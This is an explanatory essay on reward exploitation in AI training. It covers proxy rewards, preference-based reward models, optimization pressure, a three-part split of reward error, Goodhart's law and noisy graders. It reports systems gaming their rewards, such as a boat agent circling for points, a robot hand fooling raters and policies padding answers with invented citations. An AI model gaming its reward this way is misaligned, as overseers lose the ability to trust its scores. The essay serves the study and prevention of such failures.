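# Reward exploitation: which failures more diverse data would fix and which would persist

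## How rewards are built, optimized and exploited

Reward exploitation, or reward hacking, is a failure of AI training in which a system comes to score well without doing what its developers wanted. It can arise wherever developers train by reward, which means scoring what the system does and using an algorithm to adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Researchers call the system in training the *policy*, a rule that turns inputs into outputs or actions. For example, a chatbot is a policy that turns prompts into responses, and a game-playing agent is a policy that turns screens into moves.

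The *intended reward* is the score an outcome would get from a judge who applied exactly what the designers want. Nobody has such a judge, so training uses a *proxy reward*, a score that can be computed but only approximates the intended one. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) ranked the kinds of grader a developer might use. They put a perfect grader at the top, called it unattainable, and treated both human annotators and AI models as approximations to it. Reward exploitation means raising the proxy reward without raising the intended reward.

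A proxy reward that doubled every score would be inaccurate but harmless, because it would still put outputs in the right order. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Wang, Tian and colleagues count a reward as misspecified when it ranks outputs differently from the intended reward. They note that early in training, a high proxy score usually accompanies good work. Problems arise later, when training has pushed the policy towards outputs unlike those its evaluator learned from.

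*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on training a reasoning model, gives an example. While the company trained the model against a learned score for helpfulness, the score kept rising but the model's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. A helpfulness score isn't meant to measure contest programming, so this is indirect evidence that the answers got worse. In response, DeepSeek confined preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a milder form, in which policies trained against weak AI judges earned ever higher training scores while the scores from a panel of reference judges levelled off.

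### Making the proxy

The most direct way to make a proxy is to write a formula. DeepSeek's model tended to mix Chinese and English in its reasoning, so the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. This kept the language consistent but slightly reduced coding performance. The reward is a proxy because fluent nonsense written entirely in the target language would earn the maximum score on that term.

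Reward formulas are hard to write for tasks that people recognise easily but struggle to define. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how researchers spent two hours writing a formula for a simulated robot's backflip. About 900 human judgements, which took less than an hour of a rater's time, produced a more elegant flip than the formula did.

The researchers used those judgements to train a *reward model*. A reward model learns from judgements, usually comparisons of two outputs, to predict how an evaluator would score an output. The *evaluator* is whoever or whatever supplies the judgements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, describes the procedure used for the backflip. Raters watched two clips of one to two seconds each and picked the better one. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it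 much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores.

To turn choices into scores they used the *Bradley-Terry model*, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each output a hidden score r and ties the scores to the choices like this:

P(evaluator prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If the two scores are equal, the formula gives a 50 percent chance that the evaluator picks A. The chance rises to 73 percent if A scores one point higher and 88 percent if it scores two points higher. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices the evaluators made. Christiano and colleagues added a 10 percent chance that the evaluator answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is easy.

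Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the same idea to text in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They added an output for a single score to a language model and trained the model on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They released a dataset of about 65,000 such comparisons. The formula uses only differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary, and they set it so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. A model can also make the comparisons. For its helpfulness score, DeepSeek had an earlier model of its own judge each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled, and trained the reward model on 66,000 pairs.

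The remaining option is an *automatic grader*, a program or model that scores outputs directly during training. For mathematics it can compare the final answer with a known solution, and for code it can run a set of tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises making tasks checkable by program wherever possible, because the check takes almost no resources to run and returns the same score every time. DeepSeek used such checks for mathematics, code and logic. It did not use learned reward models for those tasks because it had seen policies exploit such models in large training runs.

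No program can check whether medical advice is good, so a language model often judges it using a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria. In the version that Plesner and colleagues used for medical questions, the judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the score is the sum of the met criteria's weights divided by the total of the positive weights. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for advising emergency care and 3 for asking about medication, and subtracts 4 for a wrong dose. A response that advises emergency care, doesn't ask about medication and gets the dose wrong scores (5 − 4) / 8, or 0.125. Unlike a reward model, the judge has not been fitted to a set of comparisons for this purpose.

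Developers freely combine these types of reward. In the last stage of DeepSeek's training, the reward was a sum of rule-based checks, learned scores and the language formula, so a single policy can have several kinds of flaw to exploit.

### Pushing on the proxy

The simplest way to optimize against a proxy is *best-of-n*, which draws n outputs from the policy, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the policy. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that picking the best of 64 answers beat reinforcement learning for WebGPT, an early model that answered questions by browsing the web.

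Researchers usually measure the strength of that push, called *optimization pressure*, by *KL divergence* (for Kullback–Leibler), which is a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a policy, the calculation uses many outputs drawn from the new policy. Each output's probability under the new policy is divided by its probability under the starting policy, and the KL divergence is the average of the logarithms of these ratios. It is zero if the policy has not changed. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

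For best-of-n there is a standard formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With n = 100, log n − (n − 1)/n is 4.605 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats. Restricting a policy to a set of outputs that it used to hit once in every 37 tries changes it by the same amount. The amount grows slowly with n, reaching 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and 10 nats at about n = 60,000, so best-of-n is suited to applying light optimization pressure.

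Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, and that it is close to the true value when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the n. People often leave out this condition. In their counterexample, a policy outputs 0 or 1 with equal chance, and 1 is the better answer. Best-of-100 then produces 1 practically every time. The true divergence is at most log 2, about 0.7 nats, for any n, but the formula gives 3.6 for n = 100. The formula is usually fine for paragraph-long responses, which rarely repeat word for word, but it can be far off for one-word answers.

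*Reinforcement learning* optimizes the proxy more strongly because it changes the policy, then repeats the process from the updated policy. In DeepSeek's method, the policy writes 16 responses to each question, and the proxy scores them. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's spread. It then makes the responses that scored above average more probable and the rest less probable. The first version of the model went through 10,400 such steps.

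Many developers penalize the policy for moving away from the starting policy. Stiennon and colleagues used this penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep outputs close to those the reward model saw in training, where its scores are meaningful. Their training reward was the reward model's score minus β log(new probability / starting probability), where β sets the penalty's strength. On average, the penalty equals β times the KL divergence. The penalty is optional, and Plesner and colleagues trained with effectively none.

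KL tracks optimization pressure well within one method but is a poor way to compare pressure across methods. A policy can drift in ways that increase KL without affecting the proxy or the intended reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. Within each method, they use KL to chart *overoptimization*, the stage at which a further rise in the proxy lowers the intended reward.

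The optimization pressure ordinarily used in training has been increasing. According to the RLHF Book, a textbook on training from human feedback, DeepSeek spent only about 5 percent of its model's total compute on training after pretraining, and reinforcement learning has since taken a growing share of compute for frontier models.

### Two failures that look alike

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The researchers assumed that the game's score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20 percent more on average than human players.

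A year later, OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects, using human raters' comparisons of video clips. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, and the raters approved because this looked like a grasp on screen.

The boat race and the robot hand both look like cheating, but in *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) rightly give them different causes. In the boat race, the game counted the targets correctly, but the scoring formula was wrong about what mattered. More practice under the same score could only have made the boat better at circling, because circling did earn more points. The robot hand's reward came instead from a model that had learned the raters' judgments, and the raters could not see depth in a flat picture. A thousand more comparisons from the same camera would mostly have added more mistaken approvals.

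The repairs differed accordingly. For the hand, OpenAI drew thick white lines into the scene so that raters could judge depth. For the boat, its researchers proposed replacing or supplementing the score with human demonstrations, human feedback, or a "common sense" reward inferred from many similar games. The last proposal does use more varied data, but to correct the reward, since the agent's driving was not the problem. The researchers also noted that this approach could fail, because an agent that had met only small penalties for leaving the road might wrongly conclude that leaving it matters little in a new setting where the stakes are higher.

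### What "more data" can mean

"It needs more data" is a natural reaction to either clip, and it covers at least four different remedies.

- More of the same examples. This averages out chance mistakes. In the Atari games that Christiano and colleagues tested, human labels often did about as well as 40 percent fewer labels computed from the game's true score. That suggests that much of the harm from human slips is the kind that extra labels can make good.
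- More varied examples. These supply cases in which things that usually go together come apart. If the better answer in every pair is also the longer one, no number of such pairs can separate quality from length. DeepSeek kept the preferred and rejected answers in its data at comparable lengths to guard against this.
- Fresh judgements of the policy's own outputs. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all their comparisons at the start of training. On Pong this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points and never tried to win any, so that volleys went on and on. The labels in this test came from the game's real score, so the evaluator made no mistakes. What the reward model lacked was judgements of the kind of play that the agent had since arrived at.
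- A better evaluator. The white lines did this for the robot hand. On another Atari game, Qbert, agents trained on human labels never got past the first level, and the researchers suspected that the short clips were simply confusing to judge. Clearer or longer clips would be the thing to try there, ahead of more raters.

The boat race fits none of these neatly, because its reward contained no judgements and data could help only through a new reward. The questions for any failure are therefore which of the four, if any, would reduce it, and whether what remains grows again as optimization gets stronger.

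## Three sources of error in a reward, and a test that separates them

To choose between more labels, more varied outputs, fresh judgements and a better evaluator, a developer needs to know what kind of error the reward has. Wang and colleagues write the gap between the intended reward and the proxy as a single difference, and treat long-windedness, flattery and tampering with the evaluator as different ways to exploit it. That is true, but a single difference doesn't show which remedy is needed, so it helps to split the gap into three parts.

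### Splitting the gap

Any output has four scores that matter here. The *learned reward* comes from the reward model that the developer actually trained. The *limit* is what the same kind of reward model would give after training on unlimited judgements of the same kind of outputs. The *verdict* is what the evaluator would say on seeing this particular output. The intended reward is what the output deserves. The total error is then:

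learned − intended = (learned − limit) + (limit − verdict) + (verdict − intended)

- *Sampling error* is the learned reward minus the limit. It exists because the developer has a finite number of judgements, some of them slips. More data of the same kind shrinks it.
- *Coverage error* is the limit minus the verdict. The reward model has to extrapolate to outputs unlike those in its training data, and it may do so wrongly however many familiar ones it has been through. More varied data shrinks it.
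- *Evaluator error* is the verdict minus the intended reward. Only a different evaluator shrinks it, though the same people with more time, better tools or a better camera angle count as different.

The equation is just arithmetic, so it holds for any reward as long as all four scores share a zero point. The parts can have opposite signs. If raters like long answers too much and the reward model underrates them, the errors partly cancel, and more varied data could make the reward worse by removing only one of them.

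*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives a formal basis for the distinction between sampling and coverage error. A reward model trained on judgements of the starting policy's outputs approaches the best fit for those outputs as the number of judgements grows. But the policy changes during training, and the best fit for its old outputs is generally not the best fit for its new ones. Training can therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited judgements and training steps.

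The result depends on the reward model being unable to reproduce human judgement exactly, as is normal. A language model gives every possible response some probability, however small, so with unlimited data a perfect learner would eventually see enough examples of every kind. A real reward model has limited capacity, and training fits it mainly to the common responses. Coverage error therefore depends on the reward model as well as the data, and a larger one may reduce it.

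Ackermann and colleagues' remedy uses no new labels. It gives extra weight to old judgements of outputs that the current policy has become more likely to produce. This beat standard training on summarization and chatbot tasks, but in effect it trades coverage error for sampling error. Their bound on the remaining error grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of judgements, so if some pair of outputs has become 100 times more likely, the same guarantee requires about 10,000 times as many judgements.

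Other work makes similar distinctions. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) uses three quantities to bound how far an agent falls short of the human it learns from: the shift between the situations in the data and those the agent reaches, the quality of the preference labels, and the error left by imperfect optimization. Shift corresponds to coverage error and label quality is close to evaluator error, while the optimization term concerns the policy, not its reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly matches remedies to problems, suggesting repeated data collection when policies produce unusual outputs, and fact-checking and expert labels when raters prefer fluent wrong answers.

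A hand-written formula has only evaluator error. Developers don't fit it to a sample of judgements, and it already scores every output, so it has no estimation or coverage error that more data could reduce. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) advises developers to revise the reward when its rules are wrong and to repair the environment when the agent exploits a bug, though it notes that the boundary between the two is fuzzy. In both cases, more runs under the same rules would produce the same undeserved points.

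An AI judge that scores outputs directly is in the same position. Its mistakes may well come from gaps in its own training data, and more of that data could perhaps fix them. But the judge is the evaluator for the policy being trained, so collecting more of its verdicts would repeat its mistakes.

### Ten invented citations

Suppose a developer wants answers full of correct facts, so the intended reward is one point per correct fact. The raters award that point, but they also give half a point for every invented citation because they don't look up references.

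The reward model trains on their judgements of short answers in which every sentence states one correct fact. Sentences are easier to detect than facts, so the model awards one point per sentence. By chance, it also overestimates the citation bonus at 0.6 points.

Optimization then finds an answer with 40 sentences, three correct facts and ten invented citations. The reward model gives it 40 + 6 = 46 points. If the model had been trained on unlimited short answers, it would have given 40 + 5 = 45. The raters would give 3 + 5 = 8, and the answer deserves 3. The table shows how many undeserved points come from each source, and how those numbers change as the developer spends money on the problem.

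| What the developer has | Sampling error | Coverage error | Evaluator error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original labels | 1 | 37 | 5 | 43 |
| 100 times as many labels | 0.1 | 37 | 5 | 42.1 |
| Those labels, plus enough long, padded answers | 0.1 | 0 | 5 | 5.1 |
| The same amount of data from raters who check citations | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

With 100 times as many labels, the sampling error falls to a tenth, because chance errors typically shrink with the square root of the sample size. The long answers give the reward model examples in which more sentences don't mean more facts, which corrects the coverage error. Together these changes remove 88 percent of the excess reward, and a developer watching the total might reasonably conclude that more data was fixing the problem.

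But the ten invented citations still earn five points. These raters would give an honest answer with seven facts 7 points and rank it below the fabricated one, which gets 8. More labels only make the reward model's estimate of half a point per invented citation more precise. And since inventing a citation is much easier than finding a fact, a policy under more optimization pressure can add more of them.

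Real users seem to have a milder version of this bias. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected over 12,000 votes between pairs of answers from chatbots with web search. They had a language model check the citations in about 800 conversations, then estimated how strongly different features were associated with winning votes. Citations that supported their claims had nearly the same coefficient (0.285) as irrelevant ones (0.273), which pointed to real pages. The finding is only a correlation, and answers with many citations may have been better in other ways. Still, it is consistent with many users noticing citations but not clicking on them.

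### The unlimited-data test

The split suggests testing any case of reward exploitation by asking whether the failure would remain if the same evaluator had judged every possible output. If it would, it comes from evaluator error. Otherwise, it came from sampling or coverage error, and data could in principle have prevented it.

The test gives clear answers for the cases in the previous section. The endless volleys on Pong would have disappeared, so they came from coverage error. The robot hand's hovering and the boat's circling would have remained, so both came from evaluator error.

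In an older post about inferring what people want from what they do, Christiano imagined having unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of how a person would act after any sequence of observations. Working out what the person wants would still be an open problem, because the table does not separate mistakes from intended actions. A perfect model of the person would only imitate them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) raises a related worry that reward models learn what people approve of rather than what benefits them.

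A developer can't have every output judged, but can run the part of the test that matters by showing the evaluator what the optimized policy produces. If the reward model scores these outputs highly but the evaluator, asked afresh, dislikes them, the fault is in sampling or coverage, and the developer can use the new judgements to start repairing it. Retraining on a larger set of the original kind would help distinguish the two, because if the failure shrinks, sampling error was at least part of the cause. If the evaluator approves of the outputs but a more careful judge objects, the fault is the evaluator's. This version of the test requires a more careful judge, and for some tasks there may not be one.

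The test also affects how to read experiments. Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization with a *gold reward model*, a large reward model that stands in for human judges and whose scores count as the truth, so evaluator error is zero by construction. They say the main limitation of their work is that it omits any mismatch between labels and human intent. When more data helps in an experiment like this, it reduces sampling and coverage error, and the result can't be extended to raters' own mistakes.

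In one failure outside these three sources of error, the reward is correct but the policy learns the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent that had learned by following an expert kept following a partner that took the wrong route, even as its correctly computed reward grew more negative.

### How this relates to Goodhart's law

*Goodhart's law*, named after Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into four kinds, which researchers often use to discuss reward exploitation. These only partly match the three-term split, which sorts errors by what would fix them rather than by how the proxy came to differ from the goal.

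*Regressional* Goodhart happens when the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so that picking the highest scores also picks noise that happens to be high. Sampling error fits this description, but it shrinks with more data, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant say that regressional Goodhart is unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Measuring everyone's height a thousand times would not help much, because the noise here is all the skill that height leaves out, which counts as evaluator error.

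*Extremal* Goodhart happens when selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, which roughly correspond to sampling error and coverage error. But not all of Manheim and Garrabrant's subtypes of extremal Goodhart are coverage error. In one, somebody fits too simple a model to ordinary cases and it fails on unusual ones, as when a straight line fits only the start of a curve. That is coverage error, and data from further along the curve would expose it. Another subtype includes a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. This is evaluator error, because more readings from the same gauge in stronger winds would all be too low.

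*Causal* Goodhart happens when a feature correlates with the goal without causing it. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and the policy then writes longer answers without adding information. Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate both the extremal and the causal kind, but the right fix depends on how raters would judge a long, empty answer, not on which label applies. Adding a few such answers to the data would help if raters would mark them down, but would reinforce the problem if raters like long answers for their own sake.

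Manheim and Garrabrant also classify the case of a teacher who changes the grades as causal. A policy that overwrites its own recorded score does the same thing, but this case does not fit the split well because the score no longer reflects anyone's judgment.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. Such an agent can worsen regressional effects, steer towards extremal ones or interfere causally, so this kind has no matching term.

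### Two objections

No finite dataset covers every output. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 strings of 100 words. One could therefore object that coverage error is as permanent as evaluator error, and that the test describes a situation that cannot occur.

This is partly right. Coverage error will never reach zero, and calling a failure "fixable with data" means that more data reduces it, not that anyone can collect enough to eliminate it. But training a reward model doesn't require an example of every output. In the citation example, it required only enough long answers to separate facts from sentences. Coverage error is harder to fix when a policy keeps searching for the remaining mistakes, and new data may never catch up. Even then, the two errors call for different actions, because having the evaluator label more failures corrects those caused by poor coverage but reinforces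 those caused by the evaluator's own bias.

A developer who hires fact-checkers as raters may well call the result "more diverse data", and in ordinary usage it is. But new kinds of raters change the evaluator, and variety among raters helps only so far as their errors differ. Suppose half the raters in the citation example still give half a point per invented citation, and the new half ignore citations. If the reward model learns the average, ten inventions still earn 2.5 points. If the new half instead check the citations and deduct a point for each fake, the average becomes −0.25 points per invention, so inventing citations lowers the reward.

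Some evidence suggests that changing the raters can reverse a verdict in this way. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers with access to the cited sources judged answers to scientific questions. A one-standard-deviation increase in the difference in citation count made an answer 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, whereas Search Arena users favoured more citations. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, annotators with doctoral-level training also penalized citations that didn't match the reference list. The questions and statistical controls differed from those in Search Arena, so access to sources may not explain the whole reversal.

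Simply adding more raters is less promising. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that a temporary state of mind can still bias the average of independent raters' judgements if it is common among them for long enough and pushes their judgements in one direction.

In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) show how a bias shared among annotators can affect a policy. They simulated 60 annotators who varied in how much they favoured answers signed with certain names. Between two otherwise equal answers, an annotator with the average bias would pick the favoured name about 73 percent of the time. They then trained a policy on comparisons using direct preference optimization, which doesn't need a separate reward model. The policy used the favoured and unfavoured names equally often before training, but afterwards it gave the favoured one a probability of 96 percent.

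Ferrara and colleagues proved that the votes can be used to determine how annotators' biases differ, but not the level of bias they share. Their correction removed 81 to 95 percent of the shift, but only after they had specified which feature the algorithm should monitor and decided how often the policy should use it. They could not determine the right frequency from the votes, because the votes look the same whether a feature deserves credit or every annotator is equally biased towards it.

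## Random error and how selection amplifies it

Raters misclick and guess, and a test suite sometimes times out on a correct program. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct. Errors that a policy can learn to trigger behave very differently, and a later section on automatic graders covers them.

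More data averages out random errors, but an optimizer that picks outputs by score tends to pick those whose errors raised their scores.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose three options are each worth zero, and someone estimates the value of each with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Anyone who picks the top option and expects to get its estimated value will be disappointed by that amount on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) introduces the problem with this example.

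The disappointment grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts it at about two standard deviations for 30 options. It shrinks when the options differ in true value, because the winner is then less likely to be the result of luck. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this pattern when they corrected some of the paper's original numbers.

Overfitting is closely related, because a learning algorithm picks the settings that score best on a finite sample, and some of that score comes from quirks of the sample. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the resulting overestimate of performance from Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of the best score is at least as good as the best of the average scores. Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample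 and the goal includes performance on data outside the sample.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that when people evaluate decision rules with a model fitted to past data, the reported benefits can be large and spurious even with the usual safeguards of an accurate model, data from randomized treatment, and sample splitting. A developer who reports a policy's reward-model score as its performance takes much the same risk.

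### How much of a high score is luck

For the simplest case there is an exact answer. Let X be an output's true value and Z an independent error, both normally distributed, and let the proxy be X + Z. If the error averages zero, Gao and colleagues' formula for regressional Goodhart becomes:

expected true value − mean = (proxy − mean) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

So if value and error vary equally, half of any unusually high score is luck.

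Take best-of-100 with true values that have mean 0 and variance 1. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If the error variance is also 1, the proxy's standard deviation is √2, so the winner scores about 3.55 and is worth 1.77. Averaging four independent ratings of each output would cut the error variance to 0.25. The winner would then score only 2.80 but be worth 2.24. The same calculation for other values of n gives:

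| n | Proxy score, error variance 1 | True value, error variance 1 | Proxy score, error variance 0.25 | True value, error variance 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.72 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.80 | 2.24 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.62 | 2.90 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 4.31 | 3.44 |

Random error reduces the gain from selection, but the true value of the selected output keeps rising as n, the number of outputs drawn, increases. The gap between its score and its true value also widens. At n = 100, quadrupling the number of ratings helps almost as much as drawing ten times as many outputs.

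Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior belief about the true values, which in this example means shrinking every score by the factor in the formula. If all the scores are equally noisy, shrinking corrects the expected values but doesn't change the ranking, so the choice stays the same. Shrinking can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. An output with a score of 3 from one rater has an expected value of 1.5, while one that averages 2.5 across four raters has an expected value of 2, so the second is the better pick.

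In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true reward did eventually fall as the proxy rose. They concluded that either the errors broke the formula's assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect was involved. They mostly suspected the reward model's failures on unfamiliar outputs, which the section on scaling laws discusses. Their analysis also predicts that training new reward models during optimization would reduce that decline but leave the regressional loss unchanged.

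### Heavy-tailed errors

The formula assumes normally distributed errors, so extreme errors are very rare. The outcome can be different if huge errors are uncommon rather than very rare.

The *tail* of a distribution is the probability of exceeding some large value. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if this probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that value grows, and *light-tailed* otherwise. Normal distributions are light-tailed, while power laws and financial returns are heavy-tailed. If the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually one of them is very large and the other is ordinary.

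If the errors have heavy tails and true quality does not, an output with an extremely high score is much more likely to be an ordinary answer with a giant error than an extraordinarily good answer. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows by proof what happens when only outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold are kept. If the error is independent of quality and its tail is heavy enough compared with quality's, the average true value of the kept outputs returns to the starting policy's average as the threshold rises. A stricter threshold can therefore undo the gains from a milder one. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the average true value instead grows without bound.

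They also proved that a KL penalty needn't prevent the problem. For any heavy-tailed reward, some policy has an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the starting policy as close to zero as you like. The proof constructs such a policy:

1. Pick a large reward t, and let q be the small probability that the starting policy exceeds it.
2. Raise that probability from q to c/t, for some constant c, and scale down everything else to compensate.
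3. Each of these rare outputs earns more than t, so together they add at least about (c/t) × t = c to the average reward.
4. The KL cost is roughly (c/t) × log((c/t)/q). With a heavy tail, −log q grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero as t increases.

For example, suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, with c = 10 and t = 1,000. The new policy produces such outputs 1 percent of the time instead of one time in a billion. This adds at least 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the divergence is about 0.0003 nats. If the tail is exponential instead, with a chance of e^(−t), the divergence is about 10 nats at either value of t, so the penalty works as intended.

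The new policy is almost identical to the old one, so the average of any light-tailed quantity hardly changes. If true quality is light-tailed and errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, the average proxy reward can therefore rise without limit while average true quality barely moves.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both keep growing, which could still produce real improvement. Capping the reward rules out the catastrophic case but can cause other problems. For instance, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to keep a very large loss from growing larger.

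Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two real reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter one based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens and Starling's on the Llama texts looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify, but were consistent with a light tail.

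Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the researchers also used an algorithm to search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1 percent of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.026. This is reassuring, though they searched only a tiny part of the possible sequences and measured the rewards, not the errors in them.

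Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall in their experiments, so light tails don't explain everything. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors there depended on quality, and they show that even slight dependence can break the guarantee. Suppose the error averages zero at every level of quality, but only outputs within one standard deviation of average quality have any error. Strong selection then favours these mediocre outputs over excellent ones, because error can raise only the mediocre outputs' scores. Sampling more outputs would make this worse, but collecting more ratings of each would help.

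If the errors are heavy-tailed enough, even averaging more ratings can fail. The average of a thousand draws from a *Cauchy distribution*, a standard heavy-tailed example, is just as spread out as a single draw. The median does get closer to the true center as draws are added, so how a developer combines the ratings matters more than how many there are. *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports adding Cauchy noise to the rewards for mathematics training. A small model trained with the standard group average scored 22.5 percent on one competition test, AMC23, and 32.5 percent when trained with a method built around an estimator that resists outliers. The difference is four answers on a 40-question test.

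### Random grading errors in reinforcement learning

Best-of-n sampling picks the response with the highest score, so it favors responses whose scores were raised by random error. In reinforcement learning, if the errors are drawn independently at each step, the policy has no consistent error to learn to exploit.

Automatic graders often give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They can make two kinds of mistake: a *false positive* accepts a wrong answer and a *false negative* rejects a correct one. If the grader errs at random, correct answers earn on average 1 minus the false-negative rate, and wrong answers earn the false-positive rate. The difference between these averages is:

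J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

A perfect grader has J = 1. One that accepts 20 percent of wrong answers and rejects 10 percent of correct ones has J = 0.7, so the advantage of being correct is 70 percent of what it should be. A grader that flips 40 percent of its verdicts has J = 0.2, and one that flips half has J = 0 and provides no information. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, explains that subtracting the group's average reward removes the constant part of the error, so only this scaling remains. Dividing by the group's spread adds a further factor.

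Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does over the course of training. Let p be the share of the policy's responses that are wrong and σ the spread of the noisy rewards. In the simplest version of their model:

rate of change of p = −(learning rate) × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

If J is positive, p falls towards zero, and if J is negative, p rises towards one. Noise changes how long this takes but not where p ends up, which is why the paper's title includes "rate or fate". By the paper's rough calculation, halving J doubles the training needed.

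They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems, with random errors added to the test results. The model began at about 12.8 percent accuracy on held-out problems. After two passes through the data, the averages over five runs were:

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
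| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is striking, and a grader only slightly worse than chance nearly destroyed the model's ability. The claim about fate has weaker support because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind. The experiment doesn't show whether they would have caught up.

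J doesn't fully determine the harm from grading errors either, since at J = 0.3 false positives did more harm than false negatives. The σ in the formula plausibly explains this. When most answers are wrong, a grader that makes only false negatives rarely gives any reward, so σ is small and each reward has more influence. According to the formula, learning at the model's starting accuracy begins about 2.3 times as fast with only false negatives as with only false positives.

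All this assumes that the error is drawn anew each time an output is scored. That isn't true of a reward model trained on randomly mislabelled comparisons, because once its training ends it gives the same output the same wrong score every time. A policy can learn to exploit these errors even though they came from raters' random mistakes.

### Why the tolerance has limits

The best-known evidence that models tolerate noisy rewards comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and reversed the reward of every response to a random 40 percent of questions. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose from about 5 percent to 72.02 percent, compared with 75.85 percent with clean rewards. Training collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 50 percent of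 questions.

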